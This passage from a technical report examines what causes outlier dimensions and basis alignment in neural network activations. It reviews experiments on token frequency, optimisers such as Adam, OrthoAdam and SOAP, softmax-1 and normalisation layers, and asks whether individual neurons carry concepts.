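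where the minima are over the dataset and the angle brackets denote averages. The condition depends on the sources' extreme values and pairwise correlations, but not on $\lambda$ or directly on their kurtosis. Even correlated sources separate if the data include every combination of their extreme values. Removing a single input can change the best solution from separate to mixed, although this sensitivity comes partly from requiring perfect reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues relaxed that requirement, the solution ignored very rare inputs.

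Experiments on small nonlinear networks tested the idea by changing only the data. In one task, each image had 81 pixels with one switched on, and the network had to report which of nine regions contained that pixel and its position within the region. The network had 25 hidden ReLU neurons and was trained using Adam, with penalties on weights and activations. With all 81 combinations in the data, separate groups of neurons encoded region and position. Removing several combinations from one corner of the region-by-position grid made neurons respond to both. Removing combinations along the diagonal, or repeating them to create a correlation, had much less effect.

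Without the penalties and the non-negativity constraint, neurons responded to both region and position even with the full data. Those networks also used Adam, so Adam's bias toward the parameter axes wasn't enough to separate the sources.

The experiments measured how much of each neuron's information concerned a single source. This measure can move in the opposite direction from kurtosis. A neuron that simply tracked one of these nine-valued sources would have a kurtosis of about 1.8 over inputs, while a neuron that mixed two independent sources equally would have a kurtosis of about 2.4.

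### Frequent tokens and outlier dimensions

Language is different because its most striking statistic is its unequal word frequencies. By Zipf's law, the $k$-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) connects this inequality to outlier dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa.

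When BERT-base processed Wikipedia text, a token's frequency in the training data correlated much more strongly with the size of its activation at the outlier coordinates 308 and 381 than at random coordinates. The correlation was strongest in the early layers for coordinate 308 and in the middle layers for coordinate 381. Leaving out BERT's special marker tokens, which are very common, didn't change the overall trend. With both outliers disabled, the model predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often.

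Frequency could therefore be part of the shared component that an outlier dimension needs. Kovaleva and colleagues attributed the outliers' disruptive effect to large normalisation scales and biases at the same coordinate throughout the model. The two accounts are compatible because a model could represent frequency at a coordinate that its normalisation layers amplify.

To test whether frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three copies of BERT-medium from the same starting weights on differently processed text. The first version of the text had a separator token after every sentence. The second had one after every 256 tokens, which made separators about ten times rarer. The third kept the sentence separators but replaced a large share of the occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether a model can judge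 if one sentence follows from another, before and after disabling the most damaging outlier.

| Training text | Full model | Outlier disabled | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator after each sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% | 12.7 |
| Separator after each 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% | 31.8 |
| Fewer common tokens | 76.8% | 74.4% | 2.4 |

The third row is the best evidence here that token frequency matters. But replacing the tokens also garbled the text and made the model worse, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could partly explain the smaller drop. The second row doesn't fit a simple frequency account, since making a very common token rarer made disabling the outlier more damaging. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more heavily on its outlier because it had only one important outlier.

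These results show how much a model depends on an outlier, not how large the outlier is or how closely the activations align with the axes. The third model still developed two outliers, at coordinates 353 and 362, whereas the most damaging outlier in the other two was at 378. The data can thus affect which coordinate becomes an outlier, even if coordinates are special because of the optimiser or the normalisation layers. But each condition had only one run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

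Evidence from other kinds of data is mixed. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, and suggest this is because these models have only 30 to 40 distinct tokens. But they found two in a vision transformer, and disabling both lowered its accuracy on the CIFAR-100 image dataset from 92.5% to 84.9%. Image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so unequal token frequencies can't be the only source of outliers.

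### How Adam treats rare tokens

Unequal frequencies also change how optimisers behave. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a simple loss in which each class $k$ has its own parameter $w_k$ and a frequency $\pi_k$. After $t$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$,

$$w_k^{(t)} = (1 - \alpha\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)},$$

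and the best value is zero. With $\alpha = 1$, 50 steps remove 99% of the error for a class that makes up 10% of the data, but only 5% for one that makes up 0.1%. Taking the sign of the gradient, as Adam approximately does, cancels $\pi_k$ and lets both parameters move at the same speed.

They also changed the data while keeping the network the same. On the standard MNIST digits, gradient descent and Adam both drove the training loss to zero. They then added about 10,000 classes with five images each, which made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. A larger image classifier showed a similar gap when class frequencies followed $1/k$, but not when they were equal. *What Does the Adam Optimizer Actually Adapt To?* (Milligan, 2025) extends the finding to imbalanced input features in networks that process graphs.

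Class imbalance doesn't by itself favour any coordinate of the residual stream, because rotating the stream leaves the class frequencies unchanged. But it complicates comparisons between Adam and SGD, because two models with the same average loss could differ in how well they predict rare tokens, and therefore in what their activations represent. Matching the loss separately for common and rare tokens would address this.

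Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, show how frequency and Adam together can create a component that all token embeddings share. A language model scores each token $i$ by multiplying its embedding $e_i$ with the final activation vector $h$, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. If $t$ is the correct token, gradient descent changes each embedding by

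$$\Delta e_i = \eta\,(\delta_{it} - p_i)\,h,$$

where $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 otherwise. The probabilities add up to 1, so these changes add up to zero and the average embedding stays where it started.

Adam divides each embedding's update by the typical size of its gradients. The running average of squared gradients turned out to be roughly proportional to token frequency, so rare tokens take relatively larger steps. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct. With $\eta = 1$, gradient descent moves their embeddings by $0.5h$, $-0.3h$ and $-0.2h$, which sum to zero. If Adam multiplies these updates by 1, 2 and 10 because the second and third tokens are rarer, the total is $-2.1h$. Over many steps, the embeddings as a whole can drift away from the origin.

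The modified optimiser Coupled Adam replaces each embedding's squared-gradient average with the mean of these averages over the vocabulary. In a 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, this reduced the length of the average embedding from 82% to 3% of the typical embedding's length and lowered the loss on held-out text from 3.03 to 2.97. For models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, the loss was slightly worse with the shorter of two training runs and about equal with the longer one.

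A large average embedding resembles an outlier dimension in that nearly all tokens share it, but it could point in any direction. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured its length and how evenly the embeddings spread out, neither of which changes under rotation, so their results don't show whether the average lies along an axis. Coupled Adam also removes differences in the squared-gradient average between tokens but keeps those between stream coordinates, and only differences between coordinates can favour an axis of the stream.

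A variant could average squared gradients over an embedding's coordinates instead of over the vocabulary. The embeddings of rare tokens would still take relatively large steps, but the updates would not depend on the stream's basis. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk mention an existing optimiser of this kind, which performed slightly worse than Adam but better than SGD. Comparing the kurtosis it produces with that produced by Coupled Adam could show which of Adam's two effects on the embeddings matters more for alignment.

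### Changing only the data

A clean test of the data's role would train the same model, with the same optimiser and starting weights, on two datasets and compare the token-wise kurtosis of the trained networks, using the controls described earlier. None of the experiments above does this for a language model trained on natural and flattened token frequencies. Puccetti and colleagues came closest, but they measured accuracy after removing outliers and damaged the text in the process.

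Splitting common tokens into interchangeable copies would flatten the frequencies without damaging the text. The most common token in the dataset used by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk makes up about 3.7% of the text. If each occurrence were replaced at random with one of 1,000 copies, each copy would make up about 0.0037%, and merging the copies would recover the original text exactly. Having to guess the right copy would add $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ to the best possible loss wherever that token was correct, but one could subtract this known amount when comparing models. The vocabulary would also grow, so a control should split tokens into the same total number of copies while keeping the copies' frequencies unequal.

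Some evidence comes from experiments on small image networks that changed only the data. Outliers appeared in He and colleagues' residual image classifier only after they whitened the images. In Bird's tanh autoencoders, standardising the pixels made the clusters more diffuse. Both changes affect the scales or correlations of the pixels, so they don't isolate the effect of sparse or heavy-tailed factors.

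Replacing the images with Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance would be a more specific test for an autoencoder. If alignment persisted, it wouldn't depend on heavy-tailed factors in the data. Each neuron's kurtosis over inputs couldn't reveal alignment before the first nonlinearity, because every neuron there would be exactly Gaussian however well the layer aligned with its axes. Token-wise kurtosis could still detect neurons whose activations differ in size. In a wide layer of independent neurons with mean 0, half with variance 1 and half with variance 9, it would be about 4.9, and a random rotation would lower it to about 3.

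## How can the shares of several causes be separated?

Most experiments on basis alignment change one part of a network or its training and keep everything else fixed. This works well if each cause contributes separately to the alignment. If the causes overlap, though, a very important factor can seem irrelevant.

### What removing one factor can hide

Suppose a model has two possible causes of alignment, A and B. Its token-wise kurtosis is 300 when both are present and 3 (the random baseline) when neither is. The table shows three ways the causes could combine.

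| How A and B combine | Both present | Only A removed | Only B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 300 | 300 | 300 | 3 |
| Alignment needs both | 300 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Each multiplies kurtosis by 10 | 300 | 30 | 30 | 3 |

If either of two causes is enough to produce alignment, removing them one at a time changes nothing, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that neither matters. If alignment needs both, removing either one eliminates it, so each seems to account for all of it. Giving each cause a fixed share makes sense only when their effects multiply.

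A cause is necessary if removing it removes the alignment. It is sufficient if alignment appears when that cause is present and the other candidates are absent. Two causes interact if the effect of changing one depends on the other. All three properties depend on the setting, so a cause can be necessary in one model but not in another.

The symmetry argument is a reason to expect the causes' effects to overlap, because fixing one violation of its three conditions leaves the others, and any of them might be enough to keep the stream aligned.

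A factorial experiment can separate the shares of several causes by training a model for every combination of the factors. Kaul and colleagues did this for two changes, OrthoAdam (Adam run in fixed random axes) and the modified attention function softmax-1.

### Softmax-1 and the first token

An attention head gives each visible token $i$ a score $s_i$ and turns the scores into weights. The ordinary softmax function and softmax-1 do this as follows:

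$$\text{softmax}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{softmax-1}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

If four tokens all score −3, softmax gives each a weight of 0.25, the same as if they had all scored +3. Softmax-1 gives each about 0.04, or 0.17 in total, so the head contributes little. The extra 1 in the denominator has the same effect on the weights as an additional token whose score is always zero.

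With ordinary softmax, a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant. In models that predict the next token, a causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones, so the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. Kaul and colleagues argue that heads therefore put unwanted attention on it.

They tested both parts of this explanation. Changing only the softmax function reduced the first token's share of all attention from 46% to 4%. In another model, they kept ordinary softmax but removed the mask among the first ten tokens. One of those ten still attracted most of the attention, but it was equally likely to be any of them. Removing the position signals left much of the first token's dominance in place.

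This connects attention to outliers because the first token also has the most extreme activations. Perhaps a very long activation vector makes it easy for every head to attend to the token, but this wouldn't explain why the vector lies along a coordinate axis.

### Four models instead of two

Kaul and colleagues trained all four combinations for three small models. The table gives token-wise kurtosis, computed with centring and averaged over layers. The last column, added for this report, shows what both changes together would give if their separate effects multiplied.

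| Model | Tokens | Neither change | Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | Both | Both, if effects multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60M | First | 313.8 | 105.6 | 260.8 | 7.6 | 88 |
| GPT-2, 60M | Others | 77.9 | 81.4 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 11 |
| GPT-2, 130M | First | 514.9 | 175.4 | 446.4 | 10.1 | 152 |
| GPT-2, 130M | Others | 141.5 | 144.2 | 20.2 | 7.3 | 21 |
| Llama 2, 130M | First | 435.0 | 208.2 | 435.8 | 4.2 | 209 |
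| Llama 2, 130M | Others | 170.0 | 181.2 | 169.5 | 6.9 | 181 |

All these models have single-scale RMSNorm and no biases in their feed-forward layers. Within each group of four, perplexity varies by less than 3%, so differences in how well the models learned are unlikely to explain the pattern.

In the smaller GPT-2 model, the optimiser accounts for most of the outliers at tokens after the first. Replacing Adam with OrthoAdam divides the activation kurtosis at those tokens by 7.3 with ordinary softmax and by 11.6 with softmax-1. Replacing ordinary softmax with softmax-1 doesn't reduce the kurtosis with Adam, and divides it by only 1.5 with OrthoAdam. The combined effect of both changes is fairly close to the product of their separate effects.

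On the first token, the effects of OrthoAdam and softmax-1 depend on each other. Switching from Adam to OrthoAdam alone divides kurtosis by only 1.2, which would make the optimiser look almost irrelevant, but the same switch divides it by 14 when softmax-1 is already in place. Softmax-1 divides kurtosis by 3 with Adam and by 34 with OrthoAdam.

The Llama-style model is the clearest case of overlap. For tokens after the first, replacing either Adam or ordinary softmax alone does not noticeably lower kurtosis, but replacing both reduces it from 170 to 6.9. Each seems sufficient to keep the outliers without the other, so testing one change at a time would have wrongly suggested that neither contributes.

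Kaul and colleagues conclude that first-token attention and outlier activations are unrelated and need separate solutions. Their attention results fit this conclusion well. Softmax-1 sharply reduced how often the first token received the most attention, while OrthoAdam changed it by a quarter at most. The GPT-2 scores after the first token also fit fairly well, but the Llama-style scores don't, because the optimiser's effect on them depended entirely on the softmax function.

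Someone should repeat the Llama-style experiment before others rely on it. With ordinary softmax, the Adam and OrthoAdam models agree to within 2% on every measure of outliers and attention. For example, their largest activations after the first token average 1,627 and 1,629. Separate runs with different optimisers would rarely match so closely. Ordinary softmax may lead this model to the same state whatever the optimiser, but accidentally training both models with Adam would produce the same pattern. Nothing in the paper indicates such a mistake, and one more run could rule it out.

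### Shares depend on the order

To assign shares, one can split the total reduction into steps. Logarithms turn the ratios into sums. For the first token of the 60-million-parameter GPT-2 model, changing the softmax function first gives

$$\ln\frac{313.8}{7.6} = \ln\frac{313.8}{105.6} + \ln\frac{105.6}{7.6}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 3.72 = 1.09 + 2.63.$$

If we change the softmax first, softmax-1 gets 29% of the credit and OrthoAdam gets 71%. If we change the optimiser first, the OrthoAdam step is 0.19 and the softmax-1 step is 3.54, so softmax-1 gets 95% and OrthoAdam gets 5%. Both calculations use the same four models and the same scores.

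Averaged over the two orders, softmax-1's share is 62% and OrthoAdam's is 38%, but these shares don't predict what either change would do by itself. For the tokens after the first, OrthoAdam's share is 83% or 102%, depending on the order. It can exceed 100% because softmax-1 slightly raises kurtosis when it comes first. For these tokens, it is reasonable to say that the optimiser causes most of the alignment. For the same tokens in the Llama-style model, whichever change comes second accounts for essentially all of the effect, so dividing the effect into shares isn't useful.

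### When the measure creates the interaction

Some of the interaction on the first token may arise because kurtosis can't exceed the width of the layer. For example, a vector with 511 Gaussian coordinates of standard deviation 1 and one outlier of 1,000 has an uncentred kurtosis of 511, almost the maximum of 512. Making the outlier ten times smaller only lowers kurtosis to 463, but a second tenfold reduction lowers it to 16.

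If two changes each shrink the outlier tenfold, whether or not the other is applied, kurtosis would therefore barely fall with either change alone but fall sharply with both. The effects on kurtosis don't multiply even though the effects on the outlier do.

The largest activation has no such ceiling. On the first token of the smaller GPT-2 model, it averages 1,856 with neither change, 305 with softmax-1, 1,420 with OrthoAdam and 93 with both. If the effects multiplied, using both changes would give 233. The measured value is 2.5 times lower than that, whereas the measured kurtosis was 11.5 times lower than predicted. Much of the apparent interaction in this model could therefore be a ceiling effect, although the largest activation also depends on the overall scale of the vector.

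The interaction remains strong in the Llama-style model. With both changes, the largest activation after the first token is 157, about one-eighth of the predicted 1,231.

Low scores cause a similar problem because kurtosis has a minimum, and near it a ratio depends more on how one defines the score than on the network. For example, Park and colleagues reduced excess kurtosis from 361.35 to 0.04 by making two changes to a model trained with Muon. That is a factor of about 9,000, but it falls to about 120 if one adds 3 to both scores to get ordinary kurtosis.

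### Crossing normalisation with the optimiser

Kaul and colleagues also trained a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model with each combination of two optimisers, Adam and OrthoAdam, and three kinds of normalisation. All six versions use softmax-1, have no biases and trained for 40,000 steps. Their perplexities are between 26.5 and 26.8.

| Normalisation | Adam | OrthoAdam | Adam divided by OrthoAdam |
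|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 244.7 | 188.4 | 1.3 |
| Per-channel RMSNorm | 230.4 | 380.9 | 0.6 |
| Single-scale RMSNorm | 140.0 | 3.0 | 47 |

Replacing LayerNorm with single-scale RMSNorm lowers kurtosis by 43% under Adam, which leaves it far above the value for a random basis, and by 98% under OrthoAdam, which brings it down to that value. If the effects of changing the optimizer and the normalization multiplied, making both changes would give a kurtosis of 108 instead of 3.0.

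This explains why replacing LayerNorm did not reduce the outliers in Elhage and colleagues' 2023 model, which was still trained with Adam. The OrthoAdam column suggests that a normalisation layer with per-channel scales can be enough to cause outliers even when Adam no longer acts along its usual axes.

The version that scores 3.0 is also a better starting point for attribution than the standard model. From there, a researcher can restore one suspected cause at a time and see whether alignment returns. Restoring Adam raises kurtosis to 140.0, restoring LayerNorm raises it to 188.4, and restoring ordinary softmax raises it to 323.0. Restoring all three together raises it to 263.7, less than restoring softmax alone.

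The three causes separately raise kurtosis by factors of about 47, 63 and 108. These effects can't multiply, because their product would put kurtosis above 300,000 in a layer where it can't exceed 768. They aren't additive either. Each cause seems to be enough on its own to produce strong outliers, which is why removing only one from a standard model reduces them so little.

The experiment doesn't separate the first token from the others, and the 323.0 probably reflects mainly the first token. LayerNorm might also act mostly at one position. Each score comes from a single run, so the gap between 188.4 and 244.7 could be noise, though the gap between 3.0 and 188.4 almost certainly isn't.

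### SOAP in three architectures

Experiments by He and colleagues allow a similar comparison for SOAP, which runs AdamW in axes computed from the gradients. They trained 125-million-parameter models with three architectures. Pre-LN applies LayerNorm before each attention and feed-forward layer. Gated attention does the same but lets heads switch off their output. The Outlier Protected design removes those normalisation layers, scales down what each layer adds to the stream, and normalises the queries and keys inside attention.

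The paper lists its optimiser settings as a series of cumulative changes, but the SOAP runs return to the small $\epsilon$ of an earlier setting. The fair comparison for SOAP is therefore AdamW with the same large learning rate and $\epsilon$, not the high-$\epsilon$ version listed just before it. The scores are channel-RMS kurtosis averaged over layers, and the last column is again a calculation added to the paper's results.

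| Architecture | AdamW | SOAP | AdamW divided by SOAP | SOAP, if effects multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 61.4 | 5.1 | 12.0 | |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The effects of the Outlier Protected design and SOAP on kurtosis are nearly multiplicative. SOAP divides kurtosis by 12 in the Pre-LN model and by 10 in the Outlier Protected model. SOAP accounts for 59% or 63% of the total reduction, depending on the order of the changes, and the architecture accounts for the rest. These shares depend less on the order than those in any other comparison here.

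Even this result depends on the scale, because the score of 1.2 is so close to the minimum of 1. If we subtract 1 from every score, SOAP's factors become 15 and roughly 55. A random basis can also score about 1.2, so there may be no alignment left at that score.

He and colleagues suggest that the extreme outliers in language models come from an interaction between normalisation before each layer and optimisers like Adam. Subtracting the kurtosis scores shows a clear interaction, since SOAP removes 56.3 points from the Pre-LN model and only 10.8 from the Outlier Protected one. Taking ratios of the same four scores shows hardly any interaction, so anyone who claims one should specify which scale they used.

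Gated attention behaves differently on either scale. Gating lowers kurtosis from 61.4 to 28.8 with AdamW but raises it from 5.1 to 16.7 with SOAP, so whether it reduces or increases outliers depends on the optimiser. This is surprising because gating, like softmax-1, lets a head do nothing, and softmax-1 worked better with a rotated optimiser than with Adam.

The effect of gating also depends on dropout. At a lower learning rate with dropout, kurtosis was 25.6 in the Pre-LN model and 4.5 in the gated model, a reduction by a factor of 5.7. Without dropout, the values were 46.7 and 28.8, a reduction by a factor of 1.6.

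Removing dropout also roughly doubled kurtosis in the Outlier Protected model, from 3.6 to 7.1. All three architectures had weaker outliers with elementwise dropout, even though it depends on the axes. This may be because a network that relied on one very large coordinate would perform worse whenever dropout removed that coordinate. Violating the symmetry conditions can apparently weaken outliers as well as strengthen them.

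### Why LayerNorm scores low with SOAP

The two sets of experiments seem to give conflicting results about LayerNorm. A LayerNorm model trained with SOAP scored 5.1, while one trained with OrthoAdam scored 188.4, even though it also had softmax-1, which the SOAP model lacked. No experiment has compared the two optimisers in the same model, so what follows is inference.

The papers define kurtosis differently, but outlier dimensions usually stay at the same coordinates, and both definitions then give high scores.

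Differences between token positions don't easily explain the gap either. Suppose the outlier in the OrthoAdam model occurred only on the first token of each 256-token sequence, with a size of 500 at one of 768 coordinates, while everything else was Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Token-wise kurtosis, averaged over all tokens, would be only about 6. Channel-RMS kurtosis, the definition used for SOAP, would be about 240, because squaring gives the first token so much weight. In the actual results, the score under the SOAP definition is the lower one.

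A more promising explanation is how each optimiser updates LayerNorm's scales. Suppose the gradient for a layer's 768 scales is nonzero at only one coordinate. Adam's first step moves that scale by the learning rate $\alpha$ and leaves the others alone. OrthoAdam first rotates the gradient, which spreads it over all 768 coordinates of the rotated axes. It then takes a step of size $\alpha$ along each of those axes and rotates the result back. If $q$ is the unit vector to which the rotation sends the original coordinate, that coordinate's scale moves by

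$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{d} |q_i| \approx \alpha\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}} \approx 22\alpha,$$

while the others typically move by about $0.6\alpha$. OrthoAdam could therefore change a single scale about 22 times as fast as Adam.

Real gradients are less concentrated than this, but the example shows that rotation removes Adam's limit on how far one parameter can move. With single-scale normalisation, this does little harm because the loss doesn't favour any coordinate of the stream. With per-channel scales, removing the limit could let a few of the scales grow quickly. That would fit the increase from 230.4 to 380.9 when OrthoAdam replaced Adam under per-channel RMSNorm, though not the small decrease under LayerNorm.

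SOAP builds its rotations for weight matrices. If the SOAP runs used ordinary Adam for the scale vectors, as implementations often do, each scale could still have changed by only about $\alpha$ per step. Training a LayerNorm model with OrthoAdam for the matrices and Adam for the scales would test this idea. If kurtosis fell well below 188, the rotated updates to the scales would be a likely cause of the higher value. Freezing all the scales at 1 would be a useful control.

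The models also differ in their training data, number of steps and use of biases, any of which could contribute to the gap.

### Comparisons that change several things at once

Some comparisons can't separate causes because they lack versions with only one of the changes. For their two larger GPT-2 models, Kaul and colleagues trained only the standard version and one with both softmax-1 and OrthoAdam. The combination clearly lowers kurtosis at those scales, but the drop could divide between the two changes as it does in the small GPT-2 models, as it does in the Llama-style model, or in some other way.

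Comparisons of finished models are even harder to interpret. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports per-channel kurtosis below 10 in several models with linear attention, which doesn't use softmax, and spikes above 30 in Qwen2.5, a standard transformer. This fits the idea that softmax contributes to outliers. But models from different developers also tend to differ in their data, training settings and other parts of their architecture, so the gap doesn't measure how much softmax contributes.

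Changing two factors together also weakens some evidence about how Adam might produce outliers. In a standard GPT-2 model, Kaul and colleagues found that the coordinates with the largest output weights had unusually small running averages of squared gradients. Adam divides by the square root of these averages, so they argue that the small averages caused disproportionately large steps. The averages were much more even in their comparison model, but that model had both OrthoAdam and softmax-1.

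The causation could also run the other way. The derivative of single-scale RMSNorm is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\text{RMS}(x)}\left(I - \hat x \hat x^\top\right), \qquad \hat x = \frac{x}{\|x\|},$$

where $\alpha$ is now the shared scale. The matrix in brackets removes the part of the gradient that points along $x$. If $x$ lies almost entirely along one coordinate, the gradient for that coordinate nearly vanishes. An outlier would therefore make its own gradients small, whatever had caused it to grow. Recording the averages early in training, before any outlier appears, would help show which came first.

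### A design that could settle the shares

A suitable experiment would cross at least three factors: Adam or a rotated version of it, per-channel or single-scale normalisation, and softmax or softmax-1. Crossing these three gives eight versions of the model. Training only half of them, a common way to save runs, would make some effects indistinguishable from interactions, which are too large here to ignore.

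The experiment should include both rotated optimisers, OrthoAdam and SOAP, if possible, because they seem to behave differently with LayerNorm. It should treat scales and embeddings the same way in both. OrthoAdam's random rotations should change from seed to seed, since the symmetry argument applies to an average over rotations.

Each version needs its own learning rate. Kaul and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.001 for both Adam and OrthoAdam, and He and colleagues kept SOAP's default settings. But the learning rate also changes kurtosis, by different amounts in different models. When He and colleagues raised it from 0.0004 to 0.001, kurtosis grew by a factor of 1.3 in the Pre-LN model and 1.7 in the Outlier Protected one, and didn't change in the gated one. A good procedure would try several rates for every version, pick the rate with the lowest loss, and also report kurtosis at the others.

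Researchers should then compare the versions both after the same number of training steps and at the same loss on held-out text. Outliers can grow and later shrink, so measuring throughout training would show whether a version with a low final score never had outliers or had them and lost them.

The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the effects being measured. He and colleagues trained eight arrangements of normalisation layers at 130 million parameters, with three seeds each. The peak channel-RMS kurtosis was 131.8 with a standard deviation of 21.2 for one arrangement, and 64.0 with a standard deviation of 49.5 for another. With that much variation, one run per version is enough to establish a fiftyfold difference but not one of 30%. Five seeds would be a reasonable minimum for estimating interactions.

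A study should report both kinds of kurtosis for each trained model, with the controls described earlier. The useful quantity is the score's distance from the same model's rotated baseline, especially for channel-RMS kurtosis, because that baseline may differ between AdamW and SOAP models. Reporting the largest activation relative to the median would help reveal ceiling effects.

Accuracy after quantization is a poor substitute for these scores. In the Pre-LN model, raising Adam's $\epsilon$ lowered kurtosis somewhat, but 8-bit perplexity rose from 59 to 216. *Advancing Model Refinement* also reports one benchmark on which a Muon-trained model degraded less under quantization than its Adam counterpart, despite having slightly higher kurtosis.

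The analysis should start with the eight scores and how much they vary across seeds. If the effects multiply, each cause has a stable share. If they overlap, it is more informative to say which causes are sufficient on their own and which removals work only in combination.

Such an experiment would need only a modest amount of compute. Eight versions with five seeds each make 40 runs. If each run trained a 130-million-parameter model on five billion tokens, as in the normalisation experiment by Kaul and colleagues, the final runs together would need roughly a quarter of the compute used to train one of their 1.4-billion-parameter models, assuming that compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. Tuning the learning rates would add to this, but much of the tuning could be done with short runs.

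## Does a high alignment score mean that single neurons carry concepts?

A high alignment score shows only that some axes are statistically unusual. A neuron on one of those axes may not represent a concept such as "dog" or "past tense". As we saw, a coordinate can be very large on most tokens and still carry very little information about the text.

Neurons can also represent concepts without raising the score. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, and the concept occurs in a fraction $p$ of inputs. The neuron's centred kurtosis over inputs is

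$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3.$$

A neuron that detects a concept perfectly has a kurtosis of 98 if the concept appears in 1% of inputs, about 3 if it appears in 21%, and 1 if it appears in half. Its kurtosis therefore depends only on how rare the concept is.

A few concept neurons may barely affect a layer's score. If 10 of a layer's 1,000 neurons mark common concepts with values of +1 or −1, and the rest are Gaussian with the same variance, token-wise kurtosis is only about 0.02 lower than in a fully Gaussian layer. Finding out what neurons represent therefore requires tests that use the content of the inputs.

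### Neurons against random directions

A common way to interpret a neuron is to look at the images that activate it most. For neuron $i$, these are the images $x$ with the largest $\phi(x)\cdot e_i$, where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector and $e_i$ is the neuron's axis. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked at these images and also at those with the largest $\phi(x)\cdot v$, where $v$ is a random direction.

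They tried this on a network for handwritten digits and on AlexNet, an early deep classifier of photographs. The images that most strongly activated a random direction had as much in common as those that most strongly activated a single neuron. One random direction in the digit network, for example, favoured digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer. However, they judged the similarity by eye and from only a few images per direction.

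In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested this conclusion with a score computed over a whole dataset. Its images came with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, textures and colours, and most labels marked the exact pixels where the concept appeared. For each unit (a channel of a convolutional layer, which produces a map of activations across the image), they did the following:

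1. They chose a threshold that the unit exceeded at 0.5% of all image locations.
2. They marked the regions of each image where the unit exceeded it.
3. They divided the overlap between these regions and a concept's labelled regions by the total area that the two covered. If a unit marks 100 pixels, the concept covers 200, and they share 50, the ratio is 50/250, or 0.2.

A unit with a ratio above 0.04 counted as a detector for the concept. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

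A random rotation of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer reduced this number by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) measured a drop in two more AlexNets, over ten repetitions, in an extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They also retrained the layers above a rotated layer and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. The rotation therefore made the units harder to interpret without removing information that the classifier needed.

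The extended version also helps explain the conflict with the 2013 result. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a random combination of units looked very consistent, but over the whole dataset the combination overlapped with the concept less than the best single unit did. Looking only at top images can make a direction seem more selective than it is.

These experiments are good evidence that individual units in image classifiers match human concepts better than random directions do. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) also reports many interpretable units in later image classifiers and generators. But a ratio of 0.04 is a low threshold, and neurons that match concepts better than random directions can still match them worse than well-chosen directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that where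 individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers can often find combinations of neurons that encode single features.

Zhou and colleagues also found that an operation can depend on the axes and still make units less interpretable. Batch normalisation standardises each unit separately, so it treats the standard axes differently from other directions. Adding it to AlexNet substantially reduced the number of concepts detected, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suggest that evening out the units' scales makes it easier for training to rotate the representation, but they didn't test this.

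### Does every basis work equally well?

In the retraining experiment, the layer after the rotation began with a linear map, which could learn to undo the rotation. Brown, Vyas and Bansal made this harder in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* by rotating activations just before a nonlinearity. They started with a convolutional network trained with SGD to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They rotated the first layer's values, froze that layer, retrained all the later ones, and then repeated this one layer at a time.

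The error remained high after retraining, similar to that of a network whose frozen layers had random weights. Rotating and freezing just one layer also raised the error, especially when that layer was deeper in the network.

For example, ReLU turns $(-1, 0.5)$ into $(0, 0.5)$ and $(-1, 0)$ into $(0, 0)$, so later layers can distinguish the two inputs. If we first rotate both vectors counterclockwise by 45 degrees, all their coordinates become negative and ReLU outputs $(0, 0)$ for both. The rotated layer preserves other distinctions, but the weights before it were trained with ReLU applied along the original axes.

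The standard basis therefore matters for what these networks compute, but this doesn't mean that their neurons represent single concepts. A neuron that responds to a mixture of unrelated things could be just as hard to replace as one that represents a single concept.

Brown and colleagues also compared separately trained networks. They paired each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other to make the paired activations as correlated as possible. The match stayed far from perfect and hardly changed with width for a standard residual network at up to 32 times its usual width. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. Giving two networks the same frozen early layers improved the match considerably, even when they shared only two blocks.

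Separately trained networks can still be equally interpretable. Zhou and colleagues found similar numbers of concept detectors in AlexNets with different random starting weights. The two studies used different architectures, but their results are compatible, because two networks can have the same number of detectors without having the same detectors.

### What do outlier dimensions encode?

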